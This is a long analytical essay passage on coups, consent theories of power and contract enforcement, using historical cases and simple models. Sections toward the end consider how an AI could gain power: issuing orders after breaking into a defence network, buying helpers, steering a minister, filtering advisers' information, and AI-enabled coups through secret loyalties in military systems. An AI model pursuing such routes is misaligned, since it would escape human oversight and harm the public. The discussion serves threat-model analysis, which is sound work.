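Coups test the claim better than biographies do, because rival commanders send contradictory orders to the same soldiers, often over the same channels, and the soldiers have to choose which to obey. The plotters against Hitler in Berlin in July 1944 had nearly everything they needed to issue convincing orders. General Friedrich Olbricht and Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg held senior posts at the headquarters of the Reserve Army, which controlled troops stationed inside Germany. They had adapted Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down unrest, and every Friday the commanders of the military districts reported to Olbricht's staff on the units set aside for it.

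*Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes the surviving drafts. In the first message, the plotters announced that Hitler was dead, accused an "unscrupulous clique of party leaders" of trying to seize power, and transferred executive authority to the army. It carried the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, who no longer held a command but whose standing the plotters hoped would be enough. A second message ordered troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters, arrest regional party leaders and senior SS officers, and close the concentration camps.

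Stauffenberg planted the bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia himself, because he had access to the briefings, and then flew back to run the coup. The plotters had meant to alert the troops before the explosion. They had done so on 15 July, when Stauffenberg did not set off the bomb, and had barely managed to pass the alert off as an exercise. According to Heinemann (2020), in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, they could not risk it twice, so the orders went out only in the afternoon. From 5 p.m. the radio reported that Hitler had survived. Most district headquarters were still decoding the plotters' message that he was dead, so they received both reports at about the same time. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* adds that counter-orders from Hitler's headquarters were arriving too. Most commanders waited, and the signals officer in the plotters'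 own building began to hold back the plotters' messages.

The orders worked where the recipients believed the story. In Paris, troops arrested the SS and security police. In Berlin, the city commandant, General Paul von Hase, who was in the plot, gave Major Otto Ernst Remer his orders shortly after 4 p.m. Remer, a convinced Nazi, sent his guard battalion to seal off the government quarter. Hase had counted on him to obey for as long as Remer believed the story.

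That lasted about three hours. A lieutenant on Remer's staff, who worked at the propaganda ministry in civilian life, grew suspicious and drove through the cordon to ask the minister, Joseph Goebbels, what was going on. He then brought Remer to see Goebbels. Remer still had doubts, so Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler. By Remer's later account, Hitler asked whether he recognised his voice. Remer did, because Hitler had given him a medal in person. Hitler gave him command of all the troops in Berlin, and Remer promised to put down the coup.

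The call is striking evidence for power through words, since Hitler turned a battalion against the plotters in one conversation from several hundred kilometres away. But he was restoring an obedience that already existed. The listener knew his voice, and a cabinet minister in the room vouched for him. The plotters had used the right machines and codes. An AI that had broken into a defence ministry's network would be in roughly the same position as the plotters at 4 p.m., able to issue orders that people would carry out until somebody checked.

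At about 10.30 p.m. officers who had not been in the plot ended it by force. They fought the conspirators in the corridors, wounded Stauffenberg and freed General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Reserve Army, whom the plotters had locked up for refusing to join. Fromm had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot in the courtyard. Hitler's headquarters had already sent word that Heinrich Himmler was replacing Fromm and that nobody was to carry out Fromm's orders. Whether or not the firing squad knew this, they obeyed the general who was standing there. Jander concludes that the plotters had put too much faith in the formula "Orders = Obedience".

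### Coups as coordination games

Most of the district commanders who waited that evening were trying to work out who would win. Naunihal Singh built a general theory of coups on this behaviour in *Seizing Power*. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers fear civil war and ending up on the losing side, so they back whichever side they expect their colleagues to back, even if they dislike it. Other writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

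A small example shows how this works. Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 4 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by waiting. If *p* is the probability of success, joining is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−4) = 5*p* − 4,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.8. An officer who puts the coup's chances at 60% therefore waits. If every officer thinks the same, they all wait and the coup fails, even if every one of them would have joined had he known that the others would.

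Suppose the head of the army announces on national television that the armed forces have taken over. If this happens in 90% of coups that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail, then by Bayes' rule the officer's estimate rises from 60% to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, and he joins. An anonymous statement persuades him less, because doomed plotters can issue one almost as easily. If it comes with 90% of successes and 60% of failures, his estimate reaches only 69%. A live appearance by the president can undo the effect of a convincing broadcast. The last row of the table assumes that presidents appear live in 10% of successful coups and 70% of failed ones.

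| What the officer has seen | Estimated chance of success | Value of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | −1.0 | Wait |
| An anonymous statement | 69% | −0.5 | Wait |
| The head of the army, by name | 87% | +0.4 | Join |
| The head of the army, then the president live | 49% | −1.5 | Wait |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a broadcast is more effective than the same words in a hundred private messages. Each officer who watches it knows that the others are watching too, so he expects them to act and raises his estimate of the coup's chances further. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that Twitter is good at spreading information but "spreads it privately". The winners can also lower the threshold for joining by punishing people who waited. If an officer who waits loses 1 when the coup succeeds, he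 joins when he puts its chances above 67%.

Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and interviewed participants for some 300 hours. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political views had little to do with the side they chose. His case studies cover Ghana and the Soviet Union. In August 1991, the Soviet junta called off its attack on the parliament, even though it had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side had spread word that the army was deserting the junta, and the junta's members came to doubt that their troops would obey.

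He also found that coups by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their credibility. Later data show the same pattern. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, recorded 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it. This counts against the idea that an outsider with a good message can take over a state, since even colonels with regiments mostly fail. But Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review that shares the book's title, points out that senior officers may succeed more often simply because they command more force.

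Other reviewers doubt that information decides so much. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz objects that plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messages and still lost, because loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks that Singh underrates belief. In 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he was alive, whatever the plotters said about their support. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers seized central Tokyo, and some generals sympathised. But no senior officer could back the rebels after the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself.

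Orbach's objection can be compatible with the game, since officers can use a belief that everyone shares to predict what the others will do. Under either explanation, the emperor's words ended the revolt because of his position.

### Algiers, Istanbul and Seoul

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They had elite parachute regiments and the local radio station. On the evening of 23 April de Gaulle went on television and radio in his old general's uniform and forbade every French person, and soldiers first of all, to carry out any of the generals' orders. Several hundred thousand conscripts were serving in Algeria, and many listened together on transistor radios in their barracks, so each knew the others had heard him. Units stopped cooperating, and the leader of the coup, Maurice Challe, gave himself up on 26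 April. From Paris, de Gaulle could send only his voice and image, but he was also the elected president and the wartime leader of the Free French, and his government paid the army.

Soldiers attempting a coup against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, closed the Bosphorus bridges at about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016 and then raided the state broadcaster. Shortly after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on a private channel, CNN Türk, through a video call on an aide's iPhone and told people to go out into the squares. Thousands did, and stood in front of tanks. The plotters later raided the studio and his hotel, but he had already left the hotel. By morning the coup had collapsed, and about 240 of its opponents were dead.

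Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, give more of the credit to the organisation around Erdoğan's phone call than to the call itself. The call reached people whom his party, which had about 10 million members, had been organising for fifteen years. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, party officials met within 15 minutes of the first news and had reached 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour. A crowd there stopped the tanks at the local base from leaving. In a survey in Istanbul, 57% of those who had gone out before Erdoğan's call were party members. The state's religious directorate told the imams of more than 86,000 mosques to recite prayers of defiance over their loudspeakers, and Istanbul's local authorities parked some 6,000 trucks and earthmovers across roads and helipads.

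The plotters' broadcast resembled the anonymous statement in the table. A newsreader read it out in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", and no general appeared. Singh told On the Media that it "lacked credibility", and that a general who shows his face is believable because he would take that risk only if he expected to win. By the same reasoning, a sender who has no face to show and nothing to risk would have trouble moving anyone past 80%. Erdoğan's video call proved that he was alive and free, but such a call would be weaker proof today because fraudsters can fake a whole meeting of executives, as they did at Arup.

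Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly, where members were gathering to vote it down. His orders were unlawful, but he was the rightful commander. No rival general was giving orders, and no one doubted that Yoon's were genuine, yet the military was slow to carry them out. Officers responsible for the restricted airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes. The head of the Army Special Warfare Command, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag people out, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon disputed the account. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn.

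Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defence Command, testified that he too had received an order to bring the members out. He told the troops following behind to wait at the Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly, and not to cross it.

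## Does power rest on the consent of those who obey?

President Yoon could not clear the National Assembly without soldiers, and officers such as Cho held the soldiers back. Political thinkers have argued for nearly five centuries that every ruler depends in the same way on the people who obey. If they are right, an AI that gave orders would also depend on people, who could refuse.

### The case for consent

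The French writer Étienne de la Boétie wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in about 1550, while he was still a student. He was puzzled that a million people would put up with one tyrant, often a weak and cowardly one. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on his subjects for the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie thought the subjects could free themselves at once, without attacking the tyrant, if they would "resolve to serve no more."

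In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people obey because of what they believe. The governed outnumber their governors, so force is always on the side of the governed, and the governors have only opinion to support them. Hume listed three such opinions: that the government is useful, that those in charge have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion."

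Hume accepted that people also obey from fear or for reward, but he argued that neither can be the original basis of a ruler's power. A tyrant's own strength does not reach far, so people fear him only if others will act for him. Someone may therefore obey a ruler he despises because he presumes that other people accept the ruler. Likewise, nobody looks to a magistrate for favours unless the magistrate already has authority or seems likely to get it. Part of this argument could fail for an AI with money, because payment relies on beliefs about property and does not require the payer to have a right to rule.

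Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, doubted that pay alone could hold a government together. He defined rule as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command, and thought that it always involves some voluntary submission, even if only from habit or calculation. Ruling many people normally takes a staff. A staff with nothing but material interests in common with its chief is unstable, so rulers also try to make people believe in their legitimacy. Weber distinguished three pure types of legitimate rule:

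- **Legal:** people obey officials because valid rules put them in office, and only within the limits of the office.
- **Traditional:** people obey a chief because long custom gives the position its rights.
- **Charismatic:** people obey a leader whom they believe to have exceptional gifts, and they tend to stop believing if the leader keeps failing.

Real rulers combine these types of authority, as De Gaulle did with the conscripts in Algeria, over whom his authority was both legal and charismatic. In an earlier lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) put more weight on rewards, calling the staff's fear of losing their pay and honours the decisive basis of their solidarity with the ruler.

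The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, separated power from violence. Power in her sense arises when people act together, so it always needs numbers, whereas violence needs weapons and can up to a point do without numbers. Governments have always been far better armed than rebels, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, arms changed hands within hours. During the student revolt of 1968, de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals, and Arendt argues that he had to win their support with concessions because he could not simply command it.

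Arendt also claims that power can never grow out of the barrel of a gun, but this depends partly on how she defines power. A robber with a gun gets his way against resistance, which is power in Weber's sense. Arendt grants that violence can destroy power. Gandhi's nonviolent campaign succeeded against Britain, but she thought that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in massacre and submission.

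The American scholar Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, was more hopeful, and turned the idea into a method of resistance. He listed six sources of a ruler's power and described how people can cut off each one:

| Source | What the ruler gets from it | How people withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Belief in the ruler's right to command | They deny the right, or give their loyalty to a rival government |
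| Human resources | People who obey and help | They disobey in numbers too large to police |
| Skills and knowledge | The work of officials, technicians and advisers | They refuse to help, or work badly on purpose |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, a shared faith or ideology | They defy the ruler openly, which weakens the habit |
| Material resources | Money, transport, communications, raw materials | They strike and boycott |
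| Sanctions | The ability to punish | Police and troops drag their feet or mutiny, and arms workers strike |

The last row matters because a ruler needs helpers to punish people who refuse, and those helpers can refuse too. Sharp adds that repression can backfire, which he calls "political jiu-jitsu". If the resisters stay peaceful, cruelty towards them may turn bystanders and even the ruler's own troops against the regime. In his account, rulers rarely come to agree with the resisters. More often they make concessions because they think they can't do better. Sometimes they have to give in because they can no longer enforce their will, and sometimes the regime falls apart so completely that nobody is left to surrender.

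### Why people keep obeying

La Boétie's advice works only if nearly everyone takes it at once. A tax inspector who stops work alone will lose the job, and the ruler will hardly notice. Like the officers in a coup, each person is better off refusing only if enough others do too. Sharp wrote that a united ruling minority can deal with unorganised subjects "one by one". He therefore thought a society's ability to resist depends on institutions that can act independently of the state, such as churches, unions and towns.

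In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model a leader who faces a threat of revolution. The leader can make it harder for people to organise, for example by restricting free assembly, or can appease them by providing more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a largely sympathetic review, Brian Martin (1989) objects that Sharp divides society too neatly into rulers and subjects. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Factory workers could in principle walk out and start production somewhere else, but the police would evict them from any private property they occupied, and the old firm could usually find new workers. Many people also benefit from the system that exploits them. Martin adds that technology affects who is able to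 refuse, since a community that can feed and shelter itself is better placed to resist. He still thinks Sharp's theory is far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compares it with.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained why a regime that most people hate can look secure. People hide their views while the opposition seems weak, which makes it seem weaker still. In his model, a person's private view *x* runs from 0, full agreement with the government, to 1, full agreement with the opposition. *S* is the share of the public, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

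*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is what a person gains from being seen to side with the opposition, and *f* is what they gain from being seen to side with the government. Each grows with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private view. The formula does not include the benefits of living under a better government, because one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs.

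Obedience can collapse suddenly. Suppose ten officials dislike their government. One will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first official protests and nobody follows. Now suppose the second official becomes slightly bolder and will join a single protester. That makes two protesters, so the third joins, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting. The office would have looked equally calm the day before in both cases.

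Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions surprise the people with the most reason to expect them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

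These objections undermine the word "consent" more than the claim that rulers depend on other people. Iranians who cheered the Shah in public and loathed him in private did not consent to his rule in any ordinary sense, but he still fell when they stopped pretending. If every act of obedience counts as consent, including handing over a wallet at knifepoint, the claim that power rests on consent is trivially true. It is more useful to say that a ruler needs certain people to act and that those people might not do so.

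### How few people a ruler needs

La Boétie himself doubted that a tyrant needs everybody. Later in his essay, he says the secret of domination is that only five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who govern provinces or handle money. In the end, millions stand to gain from the tyranny.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, developed a similar idea into a theory. They call the group whose support keeps a ruler in office the winning coalition, and everyone with a chance of joining that group the selectorate. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but he needed the support of only the Republican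 Guard and his kinsmen.

The theory explains loyalty by what a coalition member would lose by defecting. Suppose a ruler divides $100 million a year in private favours equally among the coalition, and a successful rival would draw a new coalition of the same size at random from the selectorate.

| System | Selectorate | Coalition | Yearly reward per member | Chance of a place under the rival | Expected yearly reward after defecting |
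|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military junta | 200 | 100 | $1 million | 50% | $500,000 |
| Rigged elections | 10 million | 100 | $1 million | 0.001% | $10 |
| Democracy | 10 million | 5 million | $20 | 50% | $10 |

Under rigged elections, a member who defects gives up almost the whole $1 million, because the rival can easily replace anyone. In the democracy, each person's share of the favours is worth so little that leaders have to compete by offering good policies. It is too harsh to assume that the rival chooses supporters at random, since a rival would have reason to reward the people who brought down the old ruler. But once in power, the rival might find them expensive and break the promise to reward them.

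If this theory is right, most people's refusal may not matter much. A ruler with oil revenue and a well-paid guard can survive a sullen population, but, as Hume pointed out, he cannot survive if the guard deserts him. Weber likewise allowed that a ruler with a loyal staff can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards helpless subjects, though his relationship with the staff still needs some basis.

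### How often refusal works

The best-known test of Sharp's ideas is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign sought a major change, such as removing a government, ending an occupation or seceding. They took the violent campaigns mostly from existing data on wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They collected the nonviolent ones from the literature on civil resistance, required at least 1,000 participants, and asked specialists to check the list. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its main aim within a year or two and visibly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

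The comparison supports Sharp's claim that unarmed people can defeat armed governments. It is weaker evidence that nonviolence caused the difference, because people may choose peaceful methods where they already have a good chance of winning. Nearly half of the recorded peaceful campaigns failed. Governments also crush some peaceful movements before they grow large enough for anyone to record, which would make the 53% success rate too high.

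Other researchers, including Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, object that sorting campaigns into violent and nonviolent hides the riots and arson that often accompany unarmed protest. For example, Chenoweth and Stephan classed the Iranian revolution as nonviolent, although it ended in gun battles in Tehran. If street fighting helped some of these movements win, the success rate overstates the effect of withdrawing cooperation.

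Campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller campaigns, too much reliance on street demonstrations, and governments that had learned how to respond.

### An AI that gives the orders

An AI lacks legal authority in Weber's sense because courts and armies have no procedure for taking orders that an AI issues in its own name. It has no traditional authority either, though it might one day gain charismatic authority by attracting devoted followers. For now, a tax official or a sergeant could refuse its orders without breaking any duty.

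A new ruler, such as an AI that nobody yet obeys, would have to overcome the same coordination problem that protects existing rulers. The first person to refuse a dictator takes a risk while everyone else waits, and the first person to obey the AI would also take a risk. In Kuran's model, that person would gain little from being seen on a side with hardly any supporters, and would have reason to hide any sympathy. If the AI could convince each person that many others had accepted it, some might comply without believing in it, as Hume's reasoning suggests.

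Coalition theory suggests a quicker way to gain power, since a hundred helpers are easier to win over than a nation. But Saddam Hussein's coalition stayed loyal because he controlled the treasury and could replace any member. An AI with stolen or earned money could match the pay for a while. It could not offer its helpers government posts or protection from arrest unless it already controlled part of a state.

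It would do better to speak through someone whom people already obey, such as a minister who signed whatever it drafted. La Boétie describes a tyrant's five or six favourites using him in this way. They manage him so well that people hold him responsible for their misdeeds as well as his own.

An adviser who borrows a minister's authority has limited power, because officials owe the minister obedience only within the scope of the office, and the minister can stop listening to the adviser. La Boétie warned that favourites seldom last, citing Seneca, who taught Nero as a boy and helped manage his affairs before Nero drove him to his death. An AI adviser's position would be more secure if the people it advised had no other way of finding out what was going on. In *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines a government council whose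 AI systems draft most proposals, assess the options and filter the information members receive. In Hadshar's story the systems secretly serve the executives of the companies that built them, but an AI with its own aims could use the same position.

### Machines that take the place of those who obey

Arendt thought that violence would always depend on human support unless robot soldiers were developed, which could let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She quoted a forecast that they would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. More than half a century later, armies still need people, but the possibility that they will stop needing them has become a serious concern in AI research.

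Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whose help a coup has always required. In the survey, Hadshar describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup:

- A government trains the systems to be loyal to its leader instead of the law.
- Someone gives the systems a secret loyalty, which stays in place after the army deploys them.
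- A company or country with much better hacking tools breaks into many systems at once.

The group might not need many machines. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process in which nobody has to seize power. States have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service. As AI takes over that work, states need people less, and strikes lose their force. Hadshar similarly argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after people, since healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would no longer have that reason.

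Sharp noticed something like this in foreign occupations, where most of the administrators and troops come from outside the country. The occupied people can refuse to cooperate, but the occupier depends on them less. AI could put a domestic ruler in a similar position. It could supply the skills of officials and advisers first, since that work is already largely digital. Replacing soldiers, miners and mechanics would require huge numbers of capable robots, and as long as the supply chain needed people, they could still cut off fuel and spare parts. Hadshar also lists reasons power might stay dispersed, such as strong competition between AI companies and wide public access to good models.

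Both arguments are about AI replacing the people who obey, and neither shows that people would take orders from an AI. In the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, human leaders give the orders and machines carry them out. If an AI commanded the machines itself, that would support the argument about robots rather than the one about words.

An automated army could still be designed to refuse some orders. In December 2024, soldiers stopped at the Seogang Bridge. Robots trained to obey the president would have crossed it, but robots trained to refuse unlawful orders might have stopped too.

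## Is physical force the hidden backstop behind orders, contracts and property?

Soldiers stood at the Seogang Bridge, but none are present when a tenant pays rent or a supplier delivers steel. Some thinkers hold that these peaceful dealings also depend on a physical backstop, the force that someone will eventually use against a person who defies an order, a contract or a property claim. If ordinary business does depend on it, an AI that gets things done by hiring and paying people depends on whoever commands the police.

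### From the sword to the bag of peanuts

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), just after the English civil wars: "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." He thought pride, partiality and revenge tempt people to break their agreements, so nobody can safely rely on a promise unless some power frightens the other side into keeping it.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows. A householder may fight off a burglar, for example, but a landlord who is owed rent usually has to ask a court to evict the tenant.

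The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that this force lies behind ordinary market bargains. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) answers an economist who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids peaceful uses of property without the owner's consent. For example, a person may not eat someone else's peanuts until the owner gives permission, which might cost five cents. Property law likewise keeps a worker without money from using other people's food, land and machinery, so in practice the worker has to accept some employer's terms.

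Customers and workers can also exert pressure, by withholding their cash or labour. Hale called income "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," but insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. Amodei's phrase "simply pay" relies on the distinction between paying people and coercing them. Hale's account blurs that distinction, because a wage attracts a worker only if the worker cannot just take the money.

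Cover (1986), in *Violence and the Word*, made a similar argument about judges. Legal interpretation, he wrote, "takes place in a field of pain and death." A judge's words direct police, jailers and guards, and most convicted Americans walk quietly to prison because they know that officers would otherwise drag them there. Cover retells a colleague's story about a new judge who had to pass sentence in a small robing room because the courtroom was unavailable. The defendant, at most ten feet away, shouted, begged and lurched towards him. A marshal took a long moment to restrain the man, and the judge could not leave until others had cleared the defendant's family from the only exit.

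Judges can usually count on enforcers to cooperate, but Herbert Stern could not when he presided over a hijacking trial in Berlin in 1979. Hans Detlef Alexander Tiede had used a toy gun to force a Polish airliner to land in West Berlin. West Germany was reluctant to prosecute, so the United States convened a special court in the city, which it still formally occupied, and appointed Stern, a federal judge from New Jersey. A jury convicted Tiede on one charge. By then Stern had had a long dispute with American officials over whether the US Constitution applied to the trial, and he did not trust them with a prisoner. "I will not give you this defendant", he told the government's lawyers, and he sentenced Tiede to the time he had already served. The officials controlled the guards and the cells, but they could not lawfully keep Tiede in custody unless the judge sentenced him to more time.

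Cover took his examples from criminal law, where the role of force is easy to see. He believed that property law also rests on violence, but accepted that force is not immediately at issue in many property dealings.

### An unpaid bill

Suppose a café owner in England owes a supplier £4,000 for an oven and will not pay. The supplier can pursue the debt in the following steps.

| Step | What happens | Who has to turn up |
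|---|---|---|
| Demand letter | The supplier emails a deadline and threatens to sue | Nobody |
| Claim | The supplier files a claim online, and the court posts it to the owner | Nobody, apart from whoever delivers the post |
| Judgment | The owner does not reply in time, so the supplier wins by default, without a hearing | Nobody |
| Warrant | The supplier asks the court to send a bailiff, an official who collects court debts | Nobody |
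| Visit | The bailiff comes to the café, asks for payment and lists goods to sell | The bailiff |
| Seizure | The bailiff removes the oven for auction | The bailiff and people to carry it |
| Resistance | Police arrest the owner for assaulting the bailiff | Police officers |

The supplier can get as far as the warrant without leaving a desk, and software acting for the supplier could do the same. No one has to confront the debtor in person until a bailiff arrives at the café door. English law generally does not let a bailiff break into a home on a first visit for a debt like this one, but it does allow reasonable force to enter business premises. The supplier could also ask the court to order the café's bank to pay the debt from the owner's account. This would require no visit, but bank managers know that a court can punish those who defy it.

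The last steps can affect the bargain even if they never happen. Suppose the supplier thinks it has an 80% chance of recovering the £4,000 by suing and expects to spend £200 it won't get back. The right to sue is then worth 0.8 × £4,000 − £200, or £3,000, so the supplier will refuse any lower offer. Without courts or bailiffs, that right would be worth nothing, and the supplier might accept £500. With courts and bailiffs in place, the two might settle at £3,200 over the telephone without mentioning a court.

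### Deals without lawyers

Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about how much businesses relied on contract law (*Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, 1963). Under the law of the time, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents he asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only the seller's major expenses. Buyers and sellers often exchanged forms with contradictory small print that neither side read. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years and found that between 59.5% and 75% had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract.

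One purchasing agent explained that when a problem arose, "you get the other man on the telephone". Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. Some buyers sent suppliers report cards. Lawsuits were rare. Private contracts accounted for 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in federal trial courts in fiscal year 1961, less than 5%. Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased, since all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery.

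*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) describes ranchers in Shasta County, in northern California, who ignored the law on stray cattle and often misunderstood it. Robert Ellickson conducted interviews there, mostly in 1982. In areas designated open range, a cattle owner was generally not liable when animals strayed by accident onto unfenced land. In closed range, the owner had to pay for the damage. County officials had converted areas to closed range dozens of times since 1945, so Ellickson could examine whether the rule made any difference.

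He found that it made very little difference. Nearly everyone thought that owners should control their animals in either kind of range. A neighbour who found a stray would telephone, and the owner would fetch it and apologise. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a rancher's cattle and turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt. People who kept offending faced gossip first, then reports to county officials and informal claims for money, and a lawsuit only as a last resort. Ellickson concluded that the law generally did not influence how neighbours settled these disputes.

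This is better evidence against the backstop than Macaulay's, because people cannot be bargaining over legal rights they do not know they have. But it concerns small losses among neighbours who also share water supplies and a volunteer fire department. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, adds that he seems at some points to allow that the law influences informal order through "feedback loops".

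Diamond dealers risk far larger sums. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, used bylaws and dealers' explanations to study the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" made a deal binding. Members had to bring their disputes to the club, about 150 a year, and settled most of them in compulsory conciliation. Arbitrators decided the rest and kept the outcome secret if the loser paid promptly. If a loser did not comply within ten working days, the club posted his picture on the premises and told the other diamond exchanges around the world. It could also suspend or expel him, but it used expulsion less often because an expelled dealer might feel he had nothing left to lose and take the club to court. Winners could ask a New York court to confirm an award, but they rarely needed to. Richman, in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*,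 reports that trust among the merchants has since eroded, and with it their confidence in arbitration.

The economic historian Avner Greif found a similar system among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. They sent goods to overseas agents, who could easily have stolen them. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) relies on letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. One trader, Abūn ben Sadaqa, was accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money, and complained that a merchant he had worked with was ashamed to receive his letters. He eventually cleared his name but had trouble finding partners. Greif argues that a dishonest agent risked losing the business of the whole group, not just that of the merchant he had cheated.

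Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Maghribis combined reputation with courts much as European merchants did. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts for various purposes, but he finds only four legal disputes between merchants and agents in the works his critics cite, all in Jewish courts. Such a small number shows that agents seldom ended up in court, but fear of being taken there could still have kept some of them honest.

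### When reputation is enough

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses game theory to analyse the traders' system. A simpler textbook game shows when reputation can replace force. Two traders deal with each other repeatedly. If both are honest, each earns a reward *R* in every round. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns a larger sum *T*, the temptation, but the partner never trusts him again, and from then on he earns only *P*, the punishment. The weight *w* is how much he values a pound in the next round compared with a pound now. It is lower if he is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

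Staying honest is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + …, which equals *R* ÷ (1 − *w*). Cheating is worth *T* + *wP* ÷ (1 − *w*). Honesty is therefore at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight must be at least 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, but at 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. The formula also shows why it helps if a whole group shuns a cheat. If only the victim does, the cheat can find other partners, and if that raises *P* to 2.5, the weight must be at least 0.8.

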